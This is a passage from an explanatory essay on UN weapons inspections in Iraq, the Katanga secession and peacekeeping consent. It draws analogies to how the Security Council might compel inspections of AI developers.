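On 7 July, facing these photographs and talk of tougher sanctions, Iraq declared three methods of enriching uranium. It also revealed nearly 400 tonnes of uranium that it had never reported to the IAEA.

The inspectors also found sites that the coalition's bombers had missed. At Al Atheer, which Iraq had built for its nuclear weapons programme, the main building looked unfinished, so the bombers had hit the cafeteria instead. Iraqi workers later blew up the site under the inspectors' direction.

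### Four days in a car park

In September 1991 Kay returned to Baghdad with 44 inspectors to search for documents. Iraqi officials confiscated the first documents the team found and returned them with several missing, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *UN Inspection Team Hails Compromise From Iraqi Leadership*. On 24 September the team arrived unannounced at the headquarters of the secret weapons programme, loaded more papers into its vehicles and refused to give them up. Armed Iraqis surrounded the car park and would not let the inspectors leave with the papers.

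The inspectors slept in their cars and buses for four nights while television networks reported the siege around the world. Iraq accused Kay of working for the CIA. The Council's president replied that UNSCOM alone decided which documents it could inspect. UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events* records that Iraq released the team after the president threatened enforcement by Council members. The Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Ends Siege of U.N. Nuclear Arms Inspectors* reports that the inspectors made a small concession, agreeing to give Iraq copies of what they had taken and an inventory.

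The team left with 25,000 pages, 19 hours of videotape and more than 700 rolls of film. One progress report described work on designing a nuclear bomb, and the payrolls showed how many people the programme employed.

Iraq's charge of spying was exaggerated but had some basis. *U.N. Concedes Inspectors Relayed Iraqi Nuclear Data to Washington* (Los Angeles Times, 1991) reports the UN's admission that inspectors described the documents to the US State Department by satellite telephone for the first two days of the siege. UN officials ordered them to stop. Twenty-seven of the 44 inspectors were American, and UNSCOM relied on foreign intelligence services, especially the American one, to tell it where to look. In 1999 newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's equipment to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military.

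### What the inspectors missed

UNSCOM supervised the destruction of 48 long-range missiles, more than 38,000 chemical munitions and about 690 tonnes of chemical agents. It was much slower to uncover Iraq's biological weapons. Iraq first denied having a programme and then claimed that ten scientists had done some defensive research. UNSCOM noticed that there were no managers between the directors and the technicians, and eventually established that more than 150 scientists and senior technicians had worked on the programme.

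The Al Hakam factory supposedly made pesticide and animal feed. Tucker explains that its dryer could produce particles too fine to settle on crops but the right size to reach deep into people's lungs.

On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made biological agents, but denied putting them into weapons. The next month Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then admitted filling bombs and missile warheads with anthrax and botulinum toxin, and led inspectors to a large store of documents at a chicken farm. The IAEA received a 198-page report on nuclear weapons work done in the year to June 1991, which the papers from the car park had not covered.

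The inspectors had found the biological programme largely through their own investigation, but they needed a defector to learn how far it had gone. UNSCOM demolished Al Hakam in June 1996.

### The palaces and the bombing

By 1997 the permanent members were divided, with France and Russia wanting to ease the sanctions. The US secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, said that giving up the weapons would not be enough for the United States to lift them, although paragraph 22 had promised Iraq roughly that exchange. The division gave Iraq less to fear from refusing inspections, and the US position gave it less reason to accept them. Late that year Iraq expelled UNSCOM's American inspectors for a week and declared its presidential sites, large compounds around Saddam's palaces, closed to inspection.

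UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan flew to Baghdad in February 1998 as American forces prepared to attack. Iraq agreed to open eight presidential sites if diplomats accompanied the inspectors. The Congressional Research Service's *Iraq-Kuwait* includes this agreement and Resolution 1154, in which the Security Council threatened the "severest consequences" for a breach. Inspectors toured the sites that spring and found no banned weapons, but this proved little because Iraq had had months of warning.

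In August Iraq stopped cooperating with new inspections, and at the end of October it halted nearly all of UNSCOM's remaining work. The Los Angeles Times (1998) reported that Iraq backed down in November, when a heavy American bombardment was imminent. A month later UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, told the Council that Iraq was still obstructing his staff. The final dispute was therefore about cooperation in general, no longer mainly about palaces. Butler withdrew the inspectors, and on 16 December the United States and Britain began four days of bombing.

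Earlier threats of force had got inspectors into buildings, but the bombing did not restore their access. Iraq had already suffered the punishment for refusing inspections, and it would not let UNSCOM return. Nobody searched Iraq for weapons under the Council's resolutions for nearly four years.

Kay called sanctions the only tool the inspectors had once the allies were unwilling to take serious military action. But he was uneasy about them because he thought they ruined the Iraqi middle class, the people most likely to oppose Saddam, and left the ruling party and the army unharmed.

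### Resolution 1441

In December 1999 the Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission, UNMOVIC. France, Russia and China abstained from the vote, and Iraq would not admit the new commission. In the autumn of 2002, as the United States prepared to invade, Iraq agreed to let inspectors return. On 8 November all 15 members of the Council voted for Resolution 1441, which gave Iraq "a final opportunity" to comply and warned of "serious consequences". The resolution also cancelled the special rules for presidential sites and let inspectors interview scientists in private, even outside Iraq.

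Inspections resumed that month. Cortright, Millar and colleagues (2003) report in *UN Weapons Inspections in Iraq* that inspectors carried out more than 350 inspections in the first two months, had unfettered access and found no weapons of mass destruction. In January inspectors found 11 empty chemical warheads in excellent condition, according to the IAEA (2003). They later supervised the destruction of about 70 missiles whose range exceeded the 150-kilometre limit.

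Hans Blix, the head of UNMOVIC, told the Council in March 2003 that he needed months to finish the main tasks. The United States and Britain sought a further resolution to support an invasion but gave up when France threatened a veto. The inspectors left on 18 March, and the two countries invaded without the resolution on 20 March.

### Had Iraq disarmed?

After the invasion, the United States sent the Iraq Survey Group, more than a thousand people, to look for the weapons. Kay, who led the group at first, told the Senate in January 2004, after resigning, that "we were almost all wrong". In October his successor, Charles Duelfer, reported that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stocks and ended its nuclear programme in 1991, and had given up hope of quickly getting advanced biological weapons when it lost Al Hakam. Duelfer also believed that Saddam had wanted to start again once sanctions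 ended. American troops later found about 5,000 old chemical munitions, made before 1991.

There is good evidence that inspections backed by sanctions worked in Iraq. The IAEA was able to assess Iraq's nuclear disarmament without an invasion. Its assessment, published by the Acronym Institute, found no important issues outstanding in December 1998, although the agency still had questions about past work. Iraq destroyed many weapons itself, but it did so while inspectors were in the country and its oil was under embargo.

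Sceptics argue that nobody could be sure in 2003 that Iraq had disarmed. Iraq had destroyed weapons secretly and kept poor records, which UNA-UK says created a major verification issue. If Iraq said it had destroyed 500 shells and inspectors found fragments of 300, they could not tell whether the other 200 still existed. The Washington Institute thought complete disarmament unrealistic and argued that inspections had broken down once other countries stopped firmly opposing Iraq's obstruction.

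Saddam no longer had the weapons stocks, but Iraq's behaviour made the doubts worse. The Heritage Foundation's *Disarming Iraq* pointed out that defiance had cost the country more than $120 billion in oil income, and reasonably inferred that Saddam valued his weapons highly. Duelfer attributed the defiance to Saddam's wish for Iran to think he might still have them.

### North Korea's refusal

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and admitted IAEA inspectors in 1992. Their samples suggested that it had separated plutonium, which can fuel a bomb, more often than it had declared. American satellite photographs showed two places at the Yongbyon nuclear complex where North Korea seemed to be hiding the waste. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of both, under an agreement that let it visit places North Korea had not declared. North Korea said they were military sites. On 12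 March it announced that it would leave the NPT, which lets members withdraw on three months' notice.

The IAEA reported the refusal to the Security Council, which in May called on North Korea to reconsider. China abstained from the vote and opposed sanctions. North Korea had not been defeated in a war, and its artillery could hit Seoul, so threatening it with force was far more dangerous than threatening Iraq had been.

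After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it took effect. Gallucci, who had been among the inspectors in the Baghdad car park, negotiated a 1994 deal for the United States. North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. The deal let North Korea delay inspection of the waste sites for years, and inspectors never saw them. North Korea announced its withdrawal again in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

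### Orders to governments, and the veto

The Council addressed its orders to the government of Iraq and relied on it to open the factories. The Council can also name companies, for instance when it tells every country to freeze a firm's assets, but governments still have to carry out the freeze.

A Chapter VII decision needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member. Article 27 of the Charter requires a country involved in a dispute to abstain from some votes on settling it peacefully, but not from votes under Chapter VII. The United States could therefore veto an order to inspect OpenAI or Anthropic, and China could do the same for DeepSeek. Either could also veto an inspection of a company's data centres in another country.

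The Council could still act against a developer in a country that no permanent member wanted to protect. It would first have to decide that the developer's work threatened international peace. It could then order the country's government to admit inspectors, and tell other countries to stop selling chips to that country until its government complied. Even with the powers that Kay had in Iraq, the inspectors would struggle to find a hidden model, because its weights are far easier to move than calutrons.

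## Peacekeepers, consent and a mining company: the Congo, 1960 to 1963

The inspectors in Iraq worked under an order that the Iraqi government could not lawfully refuse. UN peacekeepers carry weapons, but they normally need the consent of the government whose territory they enter. In the Congo in the early 1960s, a peacekeeping force fought the army of a breakaway province funded largely by payments from one mining company, Union Minière du Haut-Katanga.

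### The three principles

The UN Charter does not mention peacekeeping. The UN worked out its rules through practice, and UN Peacekeeping's *Principles of peacekeeping* lists three:

- The main parties to the conflict consent to the mission.
- The mission is impartial.
- It uses force only in self-defence and in defence of its mandate, the tasks that the Security Council has given it.

A committee of member states reaffirmed all three in March 2026 in the United Nations' *Report of the Special Committee on Peacekeeping Operations* (2026).

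Impartial peacekeepers may still act against someone who breaks a peace agreement. The UN compares them to a referee, who favours neither team but penalises fouls. Even if a government and a rebel leader both consent to a mission, a local militia that obeys neither may shoot at it.

Peace enforcement does not need the main parties' consent. The coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, for example, had the Security Council's permission to wage war on a state. When peacekeepers fire on a militia to protect a village in a country whose government invited them, the UN calls this robust peacekeeping. The fighting may look similar, but robust peacekeeping uses force locally and with the host's consent, even if the Council cites Chapter VII when it authorises that force.

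### When the host changes its mind

A mission can end quickly when the host state withdraws its consent, as happened in Egypt in 1967. The United Nations Emergency Force (UNEF) had stood between Egypt and Israel for more than ten years, always on the Egyptian side because Israel would not admit it. On the night of 16 May, an Egyptian officer handed the force's commander a letter asking him to withdraw his troops from the border. The commander answered that he took orders only from the UN secretary-general, U Thant.

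According to his report, published by the United Nations (1967), Thant told Egypt's ambassador that Egypt's government could order the force to leave, but its army could not. He refused to move the troops aside temporarily because that would let the two armies fight. Egypt's foreign minister sent a formal request for withdrawal at noon on 18 May, and Thant agreed that evening. The Center for Israel Education counts 20 days from Egypt's first demand to the outbreak of war on 5 June.

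Thant thought Egypt was free to end the mission whenever it liked, since the force had entered under an agreement with Egypt's president. One could argue otherwise, because Egypt had promised in 1956 to be guided "in good faith" by the General Assembly resolution that set up the force, and the UN had said it was willing to keep the force there until its task was finished. Thant could have delayed, for example by asking the General Assembly to debate Egypt's request, but he did not. The committee that advised him on the force did not ask for a debate either, according to the United Nations' *Report by the Secretary-General*.

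But a delay would probably have achieved little. Egyptian soldiers had already pushed peacekeepers out of some observation posts, and two shells had landed between UN camps. Thant explained in a later UN report that the force stopped being a buffer once Egypt's army moved up to the border. A lightly armed force could not have kept the two armies apart against Egypt's will.

Mali's military government did much the same in June 2023. Its foreign minister told the Security Council to withdraw the UN mission without delay, and two weeks later the Council ended the mission's mandate and gave it six months to leave. The mission had about 13,000 soldiers and a mandate under Chapter VII, but nobody on the Council seriously proposed keeping it in Mali against the government's wishes. Even as the mission was leaving, someone shot at a UN aircraft that was landing, according to the United Nations' *Principles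 of UN Peacekeeping* (2026), a training text.

The Institute for Security Studies' *UN peace operations review may struggle to deliver for Africa* calls this a "crisis of consent", in which host governments have more and more say over missions. It describes a review by the secretary-general that reached member states on 20 August, according to United Nations Peace Operations' *Review on the future of all forms of UN peace operations* (2026). The review proposes formal agreements in which the Council, UN officials and the host state would set out their obligations to one another. Such an agreement might make a government more reluctant to expel a mission, but Egypt expelled one despite its promise of good faith. The review also rules out peace enforcement and counter-terrorism as tasks for peacekeepers.

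Missions also depend on the Security Council's members. In August 2025 the Council renewed its force in Lebanon for the last time, until 31 December 2026. Security Council Report's *March 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) attributes much of the change there to the United States, which has pushed to close missions it considers ineffective.

### A province financed by copper

The Congo, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, became independent from Belgium on 30 June 1960. Its soldiers mutinied within a week, and Belgium sent in troops without the new government's permission. On 11 July, Moïse Tshombe, the leader of the southern province of Katanga, declared the province independent, but no country recognised it.

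Union Minière, a company run from Brussels, had mined in Katanga since 1906. In 1960 it produced about a tenth of the Western world's copper and most of its cobalt. It also owned power stations and chemical works, and provided much of the province's housing and health care. Katanga had supplied nearly half of the colony's public revenue, so the secession threatened to bankrupt the central government in Léopoldville (now Kinshasa).

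The company paid Tshombe's government the taxes it would otherwise have owed the central government in Léopoldville. Historians usually put its first advance, in the summer of 1960, at 1.25 billion Belgian francs, or about $25 million at the time. Over the next two and a half years it provided most of Katanga's revenue. Tshombe used the money to pay officials, buy aircraft and build an army, the gendarmerie, which Belgian officers and several hundred foreign mercenaries trained and often led.

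### How the Council widened the mandate

On 12 July, the Congo's president and prime minister, Joseph Kasavubu and Patrice Lumumba, asked the UN for military help. The Council agreed two days later, and about 3,500 soldiers had arrived by 18 July. The force eventually grew to nearly 20,000. Over the next 16 months the Council expanded what the soldiers could do in Katanga:

| Date | What the Council decided |
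|---|---|
| 14 July 1960 | The secretary-general may give the Congolese government military assistance. Belgium should withdraw its troops. |
| 9 August 1960 | UN troops must enter Katanga, but may not take part in any internal conflict or influence its outcome. |
| 21 February 1961 | The UN may use force as a last resort to prevent civil war. Foreign officers, advisers and mercenaries should leave. |
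| 24 November 1961 | The UN may use force to arrest and deport those foreigners. Katanga's claim to independence is invalid. |

The August limit caused a bitter dispute. Lumumba had expected UN troops to end the secession, but Dag Hammarskjöld, Thant's predecessor, told him they could not fight one side of an internal conflict. Lumumba turned to the Soviet Union for aircraft and lost power in September. In January 1961, his enemies flew him to Katanga, where soldiers shot him. The Council passed its February resolution eight days after Katanga announced his death.

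None of the four decisions mentioned Union Minière. The Council concentrated on the foreign soldiers who gave Katanga its military strength and did not order anyone to stop the payments that financed them.

Removing the foreigners went well at first. On 28 August 1961, UN troops arrested 79 of them in a day, and only one UN soldier was wounded. A second operation in September failed. Katangese troops besieged a company of Irish UN soldiers at Jadotville, a Union Minière town, and forced it to surrender. Hammarskjöld died in a plane crash on his way to meet Tshombe. The November resolution, on which Britain and France abstained, gave his successor clearer authority.

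In December, after two weeks of fighting in Katanga's capital, Élisabethville, Tshombe signed a declaration accepting the central government's authority. He then said that Katanga's assembly had to approve it, and little changed. Katanga's government could hold out as long as Union Minière kept paying it.

### Thant's plan for the copper money

In August 1962 Thant proposed a Plan of National Reconciliation, which American officials had largely drafted. It offered Katanga a federal constitution, an amnesty and a place for its soldiers in the national army. The central government, which had been receiving almost none of Union Minière's taxes, would get half of the province's tax revenue, and Katanga would keep the other half. The mines' foreign currency would go to the national monetary authority, which would return at least half of it for Katanga's needs.

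In the plan, the UN also threatened to ask governments to stop buying Katanga's copper if Tshombe did not comply. Both sides accepted the plan within weeks, but Tshombe again delayed.

The UN could not simply order Union Minière to pay someone else. It had no power to tax or fine a company, and the company's directors and bank accounts were in Belgium. So in December Thant asked Belgium to use its influence to stop the payments. He also asked Portugal, Britain and South Africa to block copper shipments, since the metal reached the sea through territories they controlled.

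Union Minière replied that if it stopped paying, Katanga might seize its plants or harm its staff. This fear was reasonable, because Tshombe's gendarmes controlled the area where the company worked and the central government had no armed force there. A legal duty to pay taxes to Léopoldville did little to protect the company's managers in Élisabethville. Belgium disliked the secession by then but was reluctant to force a private company to take that risk. The copper boycott might have changed the company's mind, but it would have needed the cooperation of Portugal and South Africa, which sympathised with Katanga, and fighting began before it could be tested.

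### The end of the secession

On 24 December 1962, Katangese gendarmes fired on UN positions around Élisabethville and shot down a UN helicopter. After four more days of shooting, the UN launched Operation Grandslam. The UN had about 13,000 troops against at least 14,000 gendarmes, but this time it had fighter aircraft, which destroyed most of Katanga's small air force on the ground. UN troops took Élisabethville and the nearby mines, then crossed the Lufira River and entered Jadotville on 3 January 1963.

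The UN troops had gone further than headquarters intended. Thant had told worried Western governments that he would give talks another chance before any advance on Jadotville, but his instructions reached the commanders too late. He sent his deputy, Ralph Bunche, to find out what had gone wrong. Few governments complained for long, since the troops had met little resistance.

Tshombe retreated to Kolwezi, the last large mining town he held. His mercenaries had placed explosives in Union Minière's plants and at the dams that powered them, and he threatened to destroy them if the UN attacked. Their loss could have deprived the Congo of its main source of income for years. The company now had good reason to want a settlement, and in mid-January its representatives agreed in Léopoldville to pass its foreign earnings to the central government. Tshombe announced that the secession was over, and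 UN troops entered Kolwezi peacefully on 21 January.

About ten people on the UN side and at least 50 on Katanga's side died in the final operation. The operation also settled the question of payments, which two years of diplomacy had failed to do. The company paid the central government once that government controlled the territory with the UN's help.

### How much was the company's doing?

UN officials in Katanga blamed Union Minière for paying taxes, and also accused it of letting the gendarmerie build armoured cars in its workshops and giving mercenaries civilian jobs as cover. The company denied helping the war effort willingly. In a 1962 book, Conor Cruise O'Brien, who had led the UN's work there in 1961, described Katanga's independence as largely a front for European interests.

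Later scholars disagree about how far that is true. The political scientist David Gibbs argues that mining interests shaped Western policy as well as the secession itself. The historians Erik Kennes and Miles Larmer object that this treats Katangese politicians as puppets. Many people in the province had their own reasons to support Tshombe, because they resented sending its wealth to a distant capital and competing with migrants from neighbouring Kasai for jobs.

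The two views are compatible. Local grievances help explain why the secession began, and the company's money explains how it lasted so long. A province with the same grievances but no copper revenue could not have paid for an air force and several hundred mercenaries.

Union Minière's claim that it acted under duress is also more convincing for 1962 than for July 1960. By 1962, gendarmes could have quickly occupied its plants. But in July 1960, Katanga barely had an army and Belgian troops were protecting the mines, so advancing money to Tshombe that summer looks much more like a choice. The company probably hoped that he would protect its property better than Lumumba would, and it changed sides when he could no longer do so.

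### Whose consent counted

Katanga's supporters complained that peacekeepers had crushed a government without its consent. The UN answered that Katanga was a province of the Congo. The Congo's recognised government had invited the force, and under international law its consent covered the whole country. Tshombe had let the first UN troops into Katanga in August 1960, but he had attached conditions and never agreed to let them end Katanga's independence.

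This answer became weaker in September 1960, when Kasavubu and Lumumba each claimed to have dismissed the other, and an army colonel, Joseph-Désiré Mobutu, then suspended them both. For nearly a year it was unclear who could consent on the Congo's behalf. The UN kept its troops there anyway, relying on the original request and the Council's resolutions. Its position improved in August 1961, when the Congo's parliament approved a new government under Cyrille Adoula, who wanted the secession to end.

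The dispute reached the International Court of Justice (1962) as a question about money, after France and the Soviet Union refused to pay their shares of the cost. The General Assembly asked the court whether spending on the Congo force and on UNEF counted as "expenses of the Organization", which members must share. The Assembly had charged members $48.5 million for the Congo force's first few months and another $100 million for most of 1961.

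In July 1962 the International Court of Justice held, by nine votes to five, that UN members had to share the costs of both forces. Objectors had argued that only the Security Council could arrange and finance military action, through special agreements with member states under Article 43 of the Charter. The court answered that Article 43 did not apply, because neither force was an enforcement action. UNEF had entered Egypt with Egypt's consent, and the UN's soldiers in the Congo "were not authorized to take military action against any State". The court added that the Council could "police a situation" without taking enforcement action against a state.

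The opinion, known as *Certain Expenses*, is weaker support for the operation than the vote suggests. The judges declined to say which articles of the Charter the Council had used. One of the nine, Jean Spiropoulos, agreed about the costs but gave no view on whether the Congo resolutions were lawful. *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Bustamante* argued that the court could not decide who should pay for an operation without first examining whether it was legal. The court also ruled in July, five months before Operation Grandslam. Its reasoning still fits that operation, since Katanga was still not a state in December, but no judge considered whether UN troops could end a secession.

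The opinion was advisory, and France and the Soviet Union still did not pay for the Congo force. The UN sold bonds to cover part of the cost and withdrew its last troops in June 1964.

### An offensive brigade, by invitation

The UN returned to the Congo in 1999 with a new mission. In November 2012 the M23 rebel group embarrassed the UN by capturing the eastern city of Goma while peacekeepers stood by. In March 2013 the Security Council added a Force Intervention Brigade of about 3,000 soldiers from Tanzania, South Africa and Malawi. Acting under Chapter VII, the Council authorised the brigade to carry out offensive operations and "neutralize" armed groups, alone or with the Congolese army, without waiting to be attacked. That November, the brigade helped the army defeat the M23.

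A force with these orders is hard to call impartial, and the Council seems to have known it. In its resolution, the Council described the brigade as exceptional and stated that it set no precedent. Critics feared that armed groups would start treating every UN soldier and aid worker in the area as an enemy. Supporters replied that a force also earned little respect by watching rebels take a city of a million people.

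But the brigade still had the host government's consent, and fought the government's enemies at its request. When the Congo asked the whole mission to leave ten years later, the UN agreed and closed its bases in one eastern province in 2024. The M23 had meanwhile returned with Rwandan support, and the government slowed the withdrawal. In January 2025 the rebels took Goma again. The mission's right to attack had made it neither independent of its host nor strong enough to hold the city.

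### Companies on a sanctions list

When the Security Council orders states to freeze companies' assets, it often lets a committee of all 15 Council members choose which companies to list. Such committees decide by consensus, so even a member without a veto in the Council can block a listing.

In March 2007 the committee for the Congo listed two gold traders in Uganda, Machanga Ltd and Uganda Commercial Impex, because their purchases benefited armed groups in the east. The UN had no officers to close their shops or bank accounts, so it depended mainly on Uganda to do so. Years later, UN investigators reported that the two companies' directors were still buying Congolese gold.

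A listing would hurt a large AI developer much more than a gold trader, who can carry on in cash under another name. The developer needs banks, chip suppliers and customers in many countries, and if those countries enforced the freeze, it could hardly do business outside its home state. The Council could promise to remove the company from the list once it had admitted inspectors.

The company would have little chance to defend itself beforehand. It could ask the UN to remove it from the list, but it could not take its case to a UN judge. In *Kadi* (2008), the EU's Court of Justice annulled a European asset freeze against a Saudi businessman on a UN list because he had not been told the evidence against him. A developer might therefore get a hearing in Europe over how the EU carried out the Council's order, though the court could not cancel the order itself.

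### What peacekeepers could do about a powerful firm

In Katanga, UN troops fought around Union Minière's plants and defeated the breakaway government that the company was paying, but they did not take over the company, which still owned its mines when they left. The Congolese state seized the mines at the end of 1966, after Union Minière refused to move its headquarters to the Congo. The government still needed people who could run the mines and sell the metal, so within weeks it hired a Belgian firm from Union Minière's own corporate group to do both.

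Peacekeepers have no mandate against a company as such. They do not normally seek a firm's consent, and a firm has no right to keep them out if the host government has let them in. But the host's permission lets them do only what the Security Council has asked of them, and they would normally also need authority under local law to search a firm's files or replace its managers.

Suppose an AI developer runs a huge data centre in one province of a poorer country, and its taxes support a provincial leader who has stopped obeying the capital. The national government invites a UN force with a mandate like that of November 1961. The soldiers could remove the leader's hired fighters, reopen the roads and guard the data centre. National inspectors could then enter it safely under a national law. But if the developer's staff had left, there might be nobody present who knew how to operate the machines.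 The company could also have erased the model from abroad before the troops arrived. Control of the ground was far more valuable in the Congo because Union Minière could not move its copper deposits.

The force would also have to avoid destroying what it had come to secure. Tshombe threatened to destroy the dams at Kolwezi to gain leverage, and a provincial leader could similarly threaten the power supply of a data centre that hospitals and banks depend on.

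If the same developer trained its models in the United States or China, the UN could not send peacekeepers to its offices without an invitation from the host government. The alternative would be enforcement under Chapter VII, which either government could veto. Neither has much reason to invite foreign soldiers, since its own police can enter the offices.
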